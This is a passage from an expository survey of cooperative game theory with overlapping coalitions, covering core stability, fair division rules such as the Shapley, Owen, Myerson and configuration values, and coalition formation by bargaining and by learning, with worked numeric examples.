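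So if one best structure can be stable under the conservative reaction, all of them can. This isn't true under the refined reaction. Zick and colleagues point to a game with two best structures, only one of which has a stable division of its earnings under that reaction.

### Convex games

Stable outcomes also exist if players become more useful as the group grows. An ordinary game is *convex* if any set of newcomers adds at least as much value to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. If the players in a convex game join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the value they add on joining, the resulting payoffs are in the core.

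When coalitions overlap, money can't move freely between them, so comparing values isn't enough. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define convexity by comparing agreements instead. Suppose a group S can take in some newcomers on terms that leave nobody in S worse off. In a convex overlapping game, any larger group that contains S but not the newcomers can also take them in without making its own members worse off, and can pay each newcomer at least as much as S would.

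If v also meets the four conditions above, such a game has a non-empty conservative core. One can construct a stable outcome by adding the players one at a time, each time choosing the agreement that gives the newcomer the highest payoff without reducing anyone else's.

Suppose some group could still gain by deviating after a newcomer joined:

- If the group doesn't include the newcomer, it could already have gained before the newcomer arrived.
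- If it includes everybody so far, its agreement would have paid the newcomer more, so the chosen agreement wasn't the best one for the newcomer.
- If it includes the newcomer and only some of the others, convexity means that the full group could have matched the newcomer's better terms, so again the chosen agreement wasn't the best one.

The construction isn't efficient in general, because each step requires solving an optimisation problem that is NP-hard for arbitrary convex games with overlapping coalitions. In an ordinary convex game, where coalitions are disjoint, one only needs to look up the values of n groups, each with one more player than the last.

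Zick, Markakis and Elkind later showed that a weaker condition is sufficient, namely that the ordinary game with characteristic function v\*(S) is convex. When three players have 2 hours each, one player earns 0, two earn 1 and three earn 2. The first player therefore adds 0 and the other two add 1 each, so the game is convex. Paying the players what they add gives 0, 1 and 1, which is stable under the conservative reaction, though less equal than 2/3 each. Without overlap, the third player adds nothing, because only one task can be completed and two players are enough for it.

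The game in which the players have 9, 1 and 1 hours is convex only if coalitions cannot overlap. With overlap, player 3 adds 1 to the value by joining player 1 alone but nothing by joining players 1 and 2, who can already do both tasks.

Convexity is sufficient for a stable outcome but not necessary. When each pair earns 1 per unit of time, the second player to join adds 1 and the third adds only ½, so the game is not convex, yet it has a stable outcome.

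### When contacts form a tree

Overlap can't destroy stability under the conservative reaction if the players' contacts form a tree. Zick and colleagues show this for players who work in pairs. They again treat v\*(S) as the characteristic function of an ordinary game, and Demange's theorem guarantees that a game on a tree has a non-empty core. The same argument works for larger coalitions.

In the game with 9, 1 and 1 hours, all three players can work with each other, so their contacts form a ring. If players 2 and 3 couldn't work together, player 1 could keep the entire 101, because the others couldn't earn anything without player 1 and no group that includes player 1 can earn more than 101.

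Zick and colleagues knew of no fast way to decide whether a stable outcome exists under the refined and optimistic reactions, even for pairs on a tree, but they also had no proof that the problem is hard.

### Agreements that survive only harsh reactions

A game may have stable outcomes under one reaction to players who deviate, and none under a more generous reaction. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give an example with three partners who have 8 hours each. A large project needs 6 hours from each partner and is worth 300. A small job needs 4 hours in total, from any of them, and is worth 2. The highest total is 302.

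Under the optimistic reaction, the partners have no stable agreement. Each needs only 6 hours for the project, so any two have 4 hours to spare, enough for the small job. If one partner gets any of the pay for the small job, the other two can do it without that partner and still collect their pay from the project.

Under the refined reaction, they can prevent this by tying up hours they don't need. Suppose partners 1 and 2 each put 7 hours into the project and 1 into the small job, while partner 3 puts in 6 and 2. They share the project's 300 equally and divide the small job's 2 into ½, ½ and 1. No two partners have more than 3 hours outside the project, which is too few to do the small job. If they withdrew even an unneeded hour from the project, they would lose 100 each, so the agreement is stable.

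This no longer works if the partners have a profitable use for every hour. If there is also an errand that takes 2 hours and pays 0.1, the highest total is 302.1, and reaching it takes all 24 hours. A stable outcome must reach this total, so the partners can't tie up any hours. The small job and the errand together pay 2.1, and some pair gets at most two thirds of that, or 1.4. That pair has 4 hours outside the project and could use them to earn 2 without changing its work on the project, so the refined core is empty.

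The conservative core isn't empty. If the partners share everything equally, each gets 100.7, and two partners could earn at most 8 without the third.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues use a different game, with seven players, to show that the conservative core can be non-empty when the refined core is empty, but in that game both cores are empty. The deviators in their argument against the refined core work only among themselves, so the deviation also succeeds under the conservative reaction.

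### Prices from a linear program

Zick and colleagues describe a large class of games that always have a stable outcome, even under the optimistic reaction. In a *linear bottleneck game*, each task requires a particular set of players, and its earnings are proportional to the smallest contribution. One of their examples is food production. Suppose a ton of milk and a ton of fruit make a batch of yoghurt, which sells for 5 if the fruit is organic and 3 if it is ordinary. A dairy farm has 10 tons of milk, and an organic fruit grower and an ordinary one have 6 tons of fruit each.

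As in the earlier linear program, the best structure maximises the sum of xⱼ · πⱼ within the players' capacities, where xⱼ is the amount that each member contributes to task j and πⱼ is what the task earns per unit. Here the farm uses 6 tons of milk with the organic fruit and the other 4 with the ordinary fruit, earning a total of 6 · 5 + 4 · 3 = 42.

Every linear program is paired with another, called its *dual*. In the dual of this one, each unit of player i's capacity has a price γᵢ. For every task j, the prices of the players it needs must add up to at least πⱼ. The dual minimizes the total price of all players' capacity subject to this constraint.

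| Player | Capacity in tons | Price per ton | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dairy farm | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Organic grower | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Ordinary grower | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The theory of linear programs guarantees that the total price equals the highest total earnings, here 42, and that the prices for every task the players carry out add up to πⱼ. Each of these tasks therefore earns exactly what its members are paid. Capacity has a price of zero if some of it goes unused, which is why the ordinary grower gets nothing.

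These payoffs are stable because no group of players can gain by withdrawing capacity. Any task the group can carry out alone earns no more than the total price of the capacity it uses. If the group reduces a task it shares with outsiders by one unit, it bears the full loss of πⱼ. That loss is at least the price of the capacity withdrawn, because πⱼ also includes the outsiders' prices.

For example, the farm could move 2 tons of milk from the organic grower to the ordinary grower, who has 2 tons of fruit left. The extra ordinary yoghurt would earn 6, but organic sales would fall by 10, and the farm would still have to pay the organic grower 12.

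Fast algorithms can solve both linear programs, so finding a stable outcome is easy if the list of tasks isn't too long. In the game where any pair earns 1 per unit of time, the dual solution is a price of ½ for each player, which gives the payoffs from the timetable. Zick and colleagues also apply the method to goods moving through a network, where the smallest capacity along a route limits how much can get through.

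### Hourly wages and Aubin's core

Threshold tasks don't earn in proportion to contributions, but a similar argument works if the players can spend all their hours on the tasks that pay most per hour. Everyone can then receive the same hourly wage. Deviators can't earn more than that wage on the hours they withdraw. They also can't earn more on the hours they leave in a shared coalition, because the outsiders must first receive their old pay. The outcome is therefore in the optimistic core. With 2, 2 and 2 hours, the players use all 6 hours and the wage is 1/3. With 9, 1 and 1 hours, the large task pays 12.5 per hour, but the players can't spend all 11 hours on it, so the argument doesn't apply.

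Aubin's core for fuzzy games is non-empty in a threshold task game only if the players can use all their hours at the best rate in this way. It requires that

r₁p₁ + … + rₙpₙ ≥ v(r)

for every vector r of fractions, where v(r) is the best total from those contributions across all tasks. To test this, let everyone withdraw the same fraction of their hours, just enough for one task with the highest pay per hour. Their combined pay for those hours is the average hourly pay times the number of hours. If the average is below the best rate, the task pays more, and Aubin's condition fails.

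The optimistic core can still be non-empty in such a case. Chalkiadakis and colleagues give the example of two players with 10 hours each. A long task takes 20 hours and pays 20, and a short one takes 7 hours and pays 9. The players earn the most by completing the long task, because two short ones pay only 18, and they can share the 20 equally. A player who left could earn 9 from a short task. The other player's hours could also earn at most 9, which is less than the 10 that player must receive, so the deviator would get nothing from them. The two players can't earn more than 20 together, so the outcome is stable under the optimistic reaction.

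Aubin's core is empty because the short task pays about 1.29 per hour, while the players earn an average of only 1. If both withdraw 70% of their hours, they can spend those 14 hours on two short tasks and earn 18. The same hours earn them only 14 on the long task, however they divide its pay of 20. Aubin's rule also lets them keep the other 30% of their old pay, for a total of 24, although the 6 hours left on the long task can't complete anything.

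Chalkiadakis and colleagues modify Aubin's condition so that it matches the conservative core in threshold task games. They count all of each participant's pay rather than a fraction of it, because conservative partners would stop paying a deviator altogether. They see no similar way to define the refined and optimistic cores for fuzzy games, whose outcomes don't show which partners a deviation would hurt.

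## Sharing payoffs fairly when groups overlap

Even when stable agreements exist, stability may not determine how much each player should get. Suppose players 1 and 2 can do one job together for 6, players 2 and 3 can do another for 6, and there is no other work. Then v({1, 2}) = v({2, 3}) = 6, v({1, 2, 3}) = 12, and every other coalition earns nothing. The core includes the division that gives player 2 nothing and the others 6 each, as well as the one that gives player 2 all 12. To choose a single division, theorists state requirements for fairness and look for a rule that meets them.

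### Dividing what each coalition adds

The best-known rule is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. One way to calculate it uses *Harsanyi dividends*, named after the economist John Harsanyi. A coalition's dividend is what it earns beyond the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over all smaller coalitions T within S.

In the example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} each have a dividend of 6. These add up to the 12 that all three players earn together, so the dividend of {1, 2, 3} is 0. As Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) explain in *The proportional Shapley value and an application*, the Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Player 2 gets 3 from each of two pairs, and players 1 and 3 each get 3 from one pair, so the payoffs are (3, 6, 3).

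Shapley started from four requirements. The payoffs must add up to what all the players earn together. Players who add the same amount to every coalition must get the same payoff, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If two games are combined into one, each player's payoff must be the sum of their payoffs in the two games.

Only one rule meets these requirements. In a game where a coalition earns d if it includes every member of some group T, and nothing otherwise, the members of T are interchangeable and everyone else adds nothing. Each member of T must therefore get d divided by the size of T. Every game is a sum of such games, one for each dividend, so adding up these shares gives each player's payoff.

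*Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) uses an equivalent description, in which the players arrive one at a time in random order and each receives the average of what they add on arrival. Player 2 adds 0 when arriving first, 6 when second and 12 when last, which averages 6.

The Shapley value divides each coalition's dividend equally among its members. Béal and colleagues study a rule that instead divides it in proportion to what the members earn alone. If two players earn 1 and 2 alone and 9 together, the pair's dividend is 9 − 1 − 2 = 6. The Shapley value gives them 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, while the proportional rule gives them 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 4 = 6.

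### Who gets credit and who does the work

The Shapley value credits players for every coalition they could join, whether or not it forms. It is a rule for dividing payoffs and does not model players belonging to several coalitions at once.

Suppose player 2 has time for only one of the two jobs. All three players together earn 6, and their dividend is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6. Each player gets 2 less than before, so the payoffs are (1, 4, 1). If players 1 and 2 do their job, player 3 gets 1 for having been available. Under Aumann and Drèze's rule that a coalition shares its earnings only among its members, player 3 would get nothing. The division isn't in the core, because players 1 and 2 get 5 in total but could earn 6 by themselves.

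The Shapley value also normally divides what the grand coalition earns, even if separate coalitions would earn more. In the earlier four-player game, it would divide 14, although two pairs can earn 16. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* instead requires the players to share the highest total that any disjoint structure can earn.

### Rules for separate groups

Aumann and Drèze apply the Shapley value separately inside each group. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, players 1 and 2 share their 6 equally and player 3 gets nothing, so the payoffs are (3, 3, 0). The requirements are the same as Shapley's, except that each group must divide exactly what it earns and only members of the same group have to be treated alike. The result doesn't depend on what player 2 could earn with player 3, although that amount can affect which divisions are in the core.

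Guillermo Owen proposed a different rule in 1977, in which groups are more like trade unions, whose members bargain together but still work with everybody else. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe two levels of bargaining, both of which use the Shapley value. The groups first divide the total among themselves, then each group divides its share among its members.

In the example, {1, 2} can earn 6 without player 3, who can earn nothing on their own. Cooperation adds another 6, which the two sides share equally, so the pair gets 9 and player 3 gets 3. Inside the pair, each player's bargaining position depends on what they could get by dealing with player 3 alone. Player 2 could get 3, half of 6, and player 1 could get nothing. They share the remaining 6 of the pair's 9 equally, so player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 6.

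The *Owen value* is therefore (3, 6, 3), the same as the Shapley value. The two are always equal when only single players and pairs have dividends, but they can differ when a job needs more than two players. Suppose the only job needs all three players and pays 12. The Shapley value gives each player 4, but the Owen value gives 6 to the pair and 6 to player 3, so the payoffs are (3, 3, 6). Players 1 and 2 together get 2 less by bargaining as a unit.

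The Owen value can also be calculated from random arrivals in which the members of each group arrive together. The order of the groups and the order of members within each group are both random.

### Conferences that share members

Neither of these rules allows a player to belong to two groups, but Myerson's *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (1980) does. Myerson calls any set of two or more players who meet to plan their cooperation a *conference*, and any collection of conferences a *conference structure*. Players can coordinate if a chain of overlapping conferences connects them, even if they never meet. Each connected group divides everything it can earn.

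Myerson calls a rule fair if cancelling a conference would reduce all its members' payoffs by the same amount. With only the conference {1, 2}, the payoffs in the example are (3, 3, 0), and with only {2, 3}, they are (0, 3, 3). If both take place, player 2 connects everyone, and the payoffs x₁, x₂ and x₃ add up to 12. Cancelling {2, 3} must lower the payoffs of players 2 and 3 equally, so x₂ − 3 = x₃. Cancelling {1, 2} must lower the payoffs of players 1 and 2 equally, so x₂ − 3 = x₁. The only solution is (3, 6, 3).

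The increase from (3, 3, 0) comes entirely from the players having more to share. Aumann and Drèze's rule would also give (3, 6, 3) if all three players formed one group. Their value is a special case of Myerson's where conferences take place only within separate groups.

Myerson proves that every game has exactly one fair rule. Suppose there were two, and take a smallest conference structure for which they differ. If any one conference is cancelled, the rules agree, so by fairness the difference between their payoffs must be the same for all members of that conference. The difference must therefore be the same for all players connected by a chain of conferences. In some connected group, one rule would then give every player more than the other does, which is impossible because both divide the same total among the group.

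To calculate the payoffs directly, one divides each coalition into the parts that can coordinate through conferences among its own members, adds up the values of these parts, and takes the Shapley value of the resulting game. Under this rule, any two players also contribute the same amount to each other's payoffs. For example, player 2 would lose 3 if player 1 withdrew from every conference, and player 1 would lose the same amount if player 2 did.

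A player can gain from being the only link between others. Suppose any two players can earn a total of 6, and so can all three together. With the conferences {1, 2} and {2, 3}, player 2 gets 4 and the others get 1 each. If players 1 and 3 also start meeting, each player gets 2.

Myerson's theorem also covers games in which players can't transfer money, and he tests it on a case from Alvin Roth. Players 1 and 2 can get ½ each by working together. Either could work with player 3 instead, but would get only ¼, while player 3 would get ¾. Roth argued that players 1 and 2 should work together, since neither can do better. If every conference takes place, Myerson's rule gives 5/12 each to players 1 and 2, and 2/12 to player 3. Myerson replies that if player 2 alone stopped meeting player 3, player 2 would drop to ¼. That is a good reason not to leave first, but players 1 and 2 could still agree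 to exclude player 3.

### Groups that arrive one after another

*Configuration values* (Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo, 2006) extends the Owen value to overlapping groups. A *coalition configuration* is a list of groups that together include every player. The groups again arrive in random order, as do the members within each group, but a player who belongs to several groups arrives with the first of them.

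If there are m groups, player i's *configuration value* is the sum of

[r!(m − r − 1)!/m!] · [t!(p − t − 1)!/p!] · [v(R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(R ∪ T)]

over each group P that includes i, each set of r groups that don't include i, and each set T of t other members of P. Here p is the size of P, and R contains all the members of the r groups. With the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the example has four equally likely cases.

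| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

Joining a second group cuts player 2's payoff from 6 to 3, although neither job is possible without player 2. The payoff falls because player 2 always arrives with the first group and so never arrives last, when they would add 12. This seems hard to defend as a fair reward for working in two teams. Albizuri and colleagues also introduce a second value, which they regard as a dual of the first. A dual here usually means that every order of arrival is reversed, so player 2 arrives with the last group and the payoffs become (1.5, 9, 1.5).

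The configuration value treats groups alike, treats members of a group alike, and gives nothing to players who add nothing. But v depends only on whether player 2 has arrived, not on which group player 2 has joined. Algaba, Rémila and Solal (2024), in *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration*, instead assign a value to each *coalition profile*, which lists who is active in each group, so a player can add value once in each group. If each pair's job pays 6 when both members are active in that pair, their extension of the configuration value gives (3, 6, 3).

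Roehl (2013) studies rules that first pay each group and then divide its pay among its members. One of these, the *position value*, treats the groups as players, calculates their Shapley values, and splits each group's payoff equally among its members. With three players, the rules differ most when the only job needs all of them.

| Rule | Groups | Two jobs for pairs | One job for all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
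| Shapley | none | (3, 6, 3) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Aumann–Drèze | {1, 2}, {3} | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Owen | {1, 2}, {3} | (3, 6, 3) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Myerson | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | (3, 6, 3) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Position | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | (3, 6, 3) | (3, 6, 3) |
| Configuration | {1, 2}, {2, 3} | (4.5, 3, 4.5) | (6, 0, 6) |

For the same overlapping groups and the same job, player 2 gets 0, 4 or 6 depending on the rule. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether a second membership is meant to connect people, give a player a second source of payoff, or commit a player to bargain together with more people.

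### Adding costs and capacity

These rules take the groups as given, and most ignore the time and other resources that membership takes. Myerson shows that in a superadditive game, adding a conference never makes its members worse off, so players might as well hold every possible conference if meeting takes no time.

Boruah, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Committee-Structured Games in a Cooperative Framework*, let value depend on both the coalition and the set of committees. In their version of the Shapley value, players arrive one by one, and a committee counts once all its members have arrived. If {1, 2} and {2, 3} are committees that each cost 2 to run, the payoffs in their example fall from (3, 6, 3) to (2, 4, 2). Player 2, who belongs to both committees, bears half of the total cost. The drawback is that one has to specify a value for every combination of a coalition and a set of committees.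 Three players have 8 coalitions and 128 possible sets of committees, which makes 1,024 combinations, and five players have about 69 billion.

One way to account for capacity is to apply the Shapley value to v\*(S), the most that group S can earn with any overlapping structure. In the earlier game where the players have 9, 1 and 1 hours, this gives them 100⅓, ⅓ and ⅓. They can achieve this division if player 1 does the large task alone and all three put an hour into the small one. This rule always gives a fair division, even when no stable one exists. Here no outcome is stable, so some players could still gain by leaving.

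### How much computation the rules need

With twenty players, each player's Shapley value is an average over 2¹⁹ = 524,288 coalitions. *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* cites a 1994 result by Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou that computing the Shapley value is *#P-complete* in general. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists.

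Deng and Papadimitriou's hard case is essentially a single threshold task, and a table can again help if capacities are small. A player gets credit when the others fall short of the threshold by no more than that player's capacity, so we only need to count coalitions of the other players by size and total capacity. For thirty players with at most 40 hours each, that takes about 35,000 entries per player.

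Calculating payoffs takes less computation when groups don't overlap. If twenty players form four groups of five, calculating each player's payoff involves 16 coalitions for the Aumann–Drèze value and 8 · 16 = 128 for the Owen value. Myerson's rule doesn't allow this reduction if the conferences connect all the players.

Some games have a direct formula for the payoffs. *A contemporary approach on revisited cost allocation using airport games* (Saavedra-Nieves and Fiestras-Janeiro, 2025) derives one for the configuration value when airlines share the cost of a runway. Flights are the players, and a flight that two airlines sell jointly belongs to both groups. Suppose two airlines each sell one flight alone and a third flight jointly, and all three flights need the same runway, which costs 6. Picking a group at random, and then a flight within it, decides which flight pays for the runway.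 On average, the shared flight pays 3 and the others pay 1.5 each.

### Dividing a player's standing

Riday and colleagues propose a rule for the related question of how much of a player's standing each group should account for when the player belongs to several known groups. For each group, they add up the player's pairwise dividends with the other members to get a score c. The group's weight is e^(βc) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the player's groups, where β is a positive number.

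In their example, a legislator has scores of 0.90 for the Finance committee, 0.10 for Budget and −0.15 for Rules. Dividing each score by their sum would give Finance 106% and Rules −18%. With β = 1, the exponential formula gives Finance 56%, Budget 25% and Rules 19%.

Riday and colleagues prove only for some players that no other formula meets their requirements. Such a player must belong to at least two groups, and one of these must have at least two other members, including one who shares no other group with the player. Player 2 in the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} doesn't meet these conditions. If player 2's scores are 1 and 0, another formula meets the same requirements but gives the first group 58% instead of 73%.

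The proof relies mainly on the requirement that when a group's score is the sum of two separate pieces of evidence, their effects on its weight must multiply. Together with continuity, this makes the formula exponential. Riday and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is a modelling choice. The theorem also fixes only the sign of β, not its size, and with β = 10, Finance would get more than 99.9%.

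The scores leave out anything that three or more members can achieve only together. If the only job needs all three players, every pairwise dividend is 0 and all groups get equal weight. Someone who sits on two committees with the legislator also counts fully towards both. Myerson's conferences and the configuration value start from given groups that can overlap, although Riday and colleagues describe existing theory as either assuming one group per player or not taking groups as given. Their own weights have a narrower use, since they don't determine what anyone is paid.

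## Reaching a structure by bargaining or by learning

The methods described so far suit someone who knows what every coalition earns and can tell the players what to do. Usually nobody is in that position, so the players have to reach a structure themselves, by negotiating or trying out partners. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, assumes that players pursue their own interests when negotiating but are bound by the agreements they make. The book discusses overlapping coalitions only in a closing chapter on directions for research.

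### Groups that affect each other

A player considering leaving a group needs to predict what everyone else will do next, but an ordinary characteristic function doesn't describe those reactions. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, start from the actions players can take. In their model, all players begin by negotiating together, and groups may leave to negotiate separately. Members of a group can commit to a joint plan, but they can't commit anyone in another group.

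For any division into rooms, a *coalitional equilibrium* is an outcome in which no group can change its plan to make at least one member better off and none worse off, given what the other groups do. If everybody is alone, this is a Nash equilibrium, in which no single player gains by changing his action. If everybody is in one room, it means that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give the example of firms that sell the same product and can form cartels. If there are m cartels, each cartel earns a fixed amount divided by (m + 1)², however many firms it contains. With a fixed amount of 144, the earnings are as follows.

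| Number of cartels | Earnings of each cartel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 23.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |

Three firms in one cartel can get 12 each. A firm that left would earn 16 if the other two stayed together. But those two would share only 16, so at least one would get 8 or less and would leave to earn 9 alone. The first firm should therefore expect to earn only 9 by leaving, and so should stay.

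Five firms that split a total of 36 equally get 7.2 each. If one leaves, the other four earn 16 together, or 4 each, and two of them can do better by forming a separate pair. There are then three cartels, counting the single firm, and each member of a pair gets 4.5. Neither pair breaks up, because the other would then break up too and every firm would get 4. The firm that left first therefore earns 9, and the total falls to 27.

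Ray and Vohra find that an agreement among all the firms can't last if there are five to eight firms, but can if there are nine. This contradicts a common view among economists, going back to Ronald Coase, that well-informed people who can make binding agreements will use every opportunity for joint gain. The result depends partly on the assumption that groups can split but never merge again, since the five firms could gain 9 in total by reuniting. Ray and Vohra report in their 2013 survey that renegotiation can restore efficiency if groups don't affect each other, but not in general.

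### One player with two binding agreements

When groups are disjoint, a binding agreement means that members carry out their group's plan. A player in two groups, however, may face conflicting plans. *Weak Coalitional Equilibrium* (Gavan, 2022) gives the example of Vietnam, which has one free trade agreement with Russia and another with Sudan, while Russia and Sudan have none with each other. It isn't clear whether Vietnam and Sudan may change something that Vietnam also settled with Russia.

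Gavan assumes that they may. This allows more deviations than a rule that requires Vietnam to honour both agreements, so an outcome that is stable under his assumption is also stable under the stricter rule.

He also counts a deviation only if every member of the deviating group gains, which is why he calls the equilibrium *weak*. Suppose player 2 hides an object for player 3 but doesn't care where it is, and player 1 looks for it. Under the original definition, players 2 and 3 would move the object away from wherever player 1 looked, player 1 would follow, and there would be no equilibrium. Under the weak definition, the object can stay put because player 2 gains nothing from moving it. The distinction disappears if player 3 can pay player 2.

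To state his existence result for overlapping coalitions, one first sorts the coalitions into clusters, so that coalitions in different clusters have no member in common. A weak coalitional equilibrium exists if each cluster meets three conditions:

- At least one player belongs to every coalition in the cluster.
- The players' possible actions form closed and bounded sets that include every mixture of two possible actions.
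- The shared player's payoff changes continuously with the cluster's joint action, and a mixture of two joint actions is never worse for that player than the worse of the two.

In the proof, the shared player in each cluster is its leader and chooses the actions of everybody in it. The last two conditions guarantee a Nash equilibrium among the leaders, so each leader does as well as possible given the other clusters' actions. Every coalition in a cluster includes the cluster's leader, so no coalition can make all its members better off.

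A choice of restaurant shows why the shared player matters. Three friends each name a restaurant and go to whichever one at least two of them name. If they all name different ones, they stay at home, which they like least.

| Friend | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If only the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} can make agreements, B is stable because friend 2 can't do better. If friends 1 and 3 can also make agreements, B is no longer stable because they both prefer A. But friends 2 and 3 prefer C to A, and friends 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so no restaurant is stable. Gavan's result doesn't apply here because no friend belongs to all three pairs.

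The result shows only that an equilibrium exists, and the one in the proof gives the shared player whatever he wants. The result also takes the list of coalitions as given. When a disjoint group breaks up, it leaves a finer division of the same players, which lets Ray and Vohra work out step by step where a departure leads. Gavan points out that overlapping coalitions have no such natural order, so it isn't clear which coalitions remain after one breaks up.

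### Separate treaties on separate issues

Countries often cooperate with different partners on different issues. Conconi and Perroni (2002) model this in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations* by splitting each country into a trade minister and an environment minister. Both want what is best for the country, but they can sign agreements with different partners. Each minister belongs to exactly one agreement, so overlapping agreements among countries become a disjoint structure of ministers. With three countries, there are five ways to group the trade ministers and five to group the environment ministers, which makes 25 combinations.

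A *tie-in rule* requires each country to have the same partners on both issues and leaves only five of these combinations. Conconi and Perroni distinguish this rule from *issue linkage*, in which countries may trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another but don't have to.

In the model, three identical countries set tariffs and pollution taxes. Each would like the other two to cut pollution while it does less itself, and any two can gain by forming a trade bloc against the third. A country considering leaving an agreement takes into account how the others would respond. The table gives payoffs for two versions of the model, with country 1's payoff first and the payoff to each of the other two countries second.

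| Agreements | Imports are 63% of demand for traded goods | Imports are 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three on both issues | 0.722, 0.722 | 0.907, 0.907 |
| All on trade, 2 and 3 on environment | 0.742, 0.697 | 0.936, 0.867 |
| All on trade, none on environment | 0.696, 0.696 | 0.870, 0.870 |
| 2 and 3 on both issues | 0.642, 0.695 | 0.923, 0.866 |
| 2 and 3 on trade, none on environment | 0.607, 0.692 | 0.859, 0.868 |
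| None | 0.656, 0.656 | 0.863, 0.863 |

In the first version, a tie-in rule helps by keeping country 1 in the environmental agreement. Without the rule, country 1 leaves that agreement but stays in the trade agreement, and gets 0.742 instead of 0.722. The other two countries keep cooperating on pollution because they would get slightly less if they stopped. With the rule, country 1 would also have to leave the trade agreement and would get only 0.642.

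In the second version, the tie-in rule does harm. Imports matter less, and pollution damage grows differently. Without the rule, if country 1 left the environmental agreement, the other two would now do better by ending their own cooperation on pollution and keeping the trade agreement. Country 1's payoff would fall from 0.907 to 0.870, so it doesn't leave. With the rule, the other two can't give up the environmental agreement without also giving up the trade agreement, which would reduce their payoff from 0.866 to 0.863. They therefore keep both, and country 1 can raise its payoff to 0.923 by leaving both.

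So linking the issues helps if it increases what a country loses by leaving, and hurts if it prevents the remaining countries from responding. Conconi and Perroni conclude that linking them is more likely to help with environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, and more likely to hurt with larger ones such as climate change.

The rule made a difference in 37% of the 190 combinations of import share and pollution parameter tested, and in nine tenths of those cases it stabilised the global agreement. Harm is therefore possible but fairly rare in this range. The results also depend on how countries bargain. If they can pay each other, for example, the rule no longer matters in the first version but still does harm in the second.

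Countries that can enforce a tie-in rule also have no obvious reason to stop there. If they banned every agreement except a global one on both issues, the three identical countries would always sign it.

### One room or many

Negotiators in these models know what each agreement would bring them. Cohen drops this assumption in the model mentioned earlier, in which consultants choose which of k rooms to enter. A consultant has k choices if limited to one room and 2ᵏ − 1 if allowed to enter one or more.

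| Rooms | One room only | One or two rooms | Any number of rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 25 | 25 | 325 | 33,554,431 |

Ten consultants choosing among five rooms have about 10 million joint choices if each enters one room, and about 820 trillion if each can enter several.

A consultant who knows how well he works with each colleague doesn't have to compare all these bundles. Entering one room doesn't reduce what he gains from another, so he can add up what his colleagues in each room are worth to him and enter every room with a positive total. If no total is positive, he picks the room with the highest one. With 25 rooms, he needs 25 sums rather than 33 million comparisons. This wouldn't work if he had to divide limited hours among the rooms.

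Cohen looks for *Nash-stable* outcomes, in which no single consultant gains by changing his own set of rooms. Any two consultants in a room get the same benefit from each other, but the benefit can differ between rooms. For example:

| Pair | Finance | Logistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose all three consultants start in both rooms. Consultant 1 gets −0.2 from finance and leaves it. Consultant 3 gets −0.1 from logistics and leaves it. Finance now has consultants 2 and 3, logistics has 1 and 2, and nobody wants to move. The sum of the benefits of all pairs that share a room rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after the first departure and to 0.8 after the second. If each consultant could enter only one room, the highest possible sum would be 0.5.

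Each move raises this sum by exactly what the mover gains. There are finitely many joint choices, so the moves must eventually stop, and a Nash-stable outcome always exists. Reaching one can take very long. Finding one is *PLS-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class where the goal is to find a solution that no single small step can improve. Nobody knows a fast general method for these problems. If two consultants can value each other differently, a stable outcome in which nobody chooses at random may not exist.

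### Learning from past assignments

In Cohen's main problem, a manager doesn't know the benefits, can't experiment, and has only M records of past assignments. The manager wants an outcome with a small *gap*, which is the most that any single consultant could gain by changing his choice. Consultants may choose their rooms at random with fixed probabilities. The algorithm makes a high estimate of what each consultant could get by changing and a low estimate of what he gets now. It then looks for the outcome that minimizes the largest difference between the two. Less data widens the margin between the estimates, so the algorithm avoids outcomes with little data.

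With detailed feedback, the records show what each consultant got from each colleague in each room. Cohen requires that, for at least one stable outcome, the records show each room at every size it could have if one consultant changed their mind.

If even one of these sizes is missing, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below ½, however many records there are. Cohen proves this with two games, each with six players and two rooms. The records show the first room with only two, four or five people, and they look the same in both games. But the room is stable with two or six people in one game, and only with five in the other, so any answer is wrong by at least ½ in one of the games.

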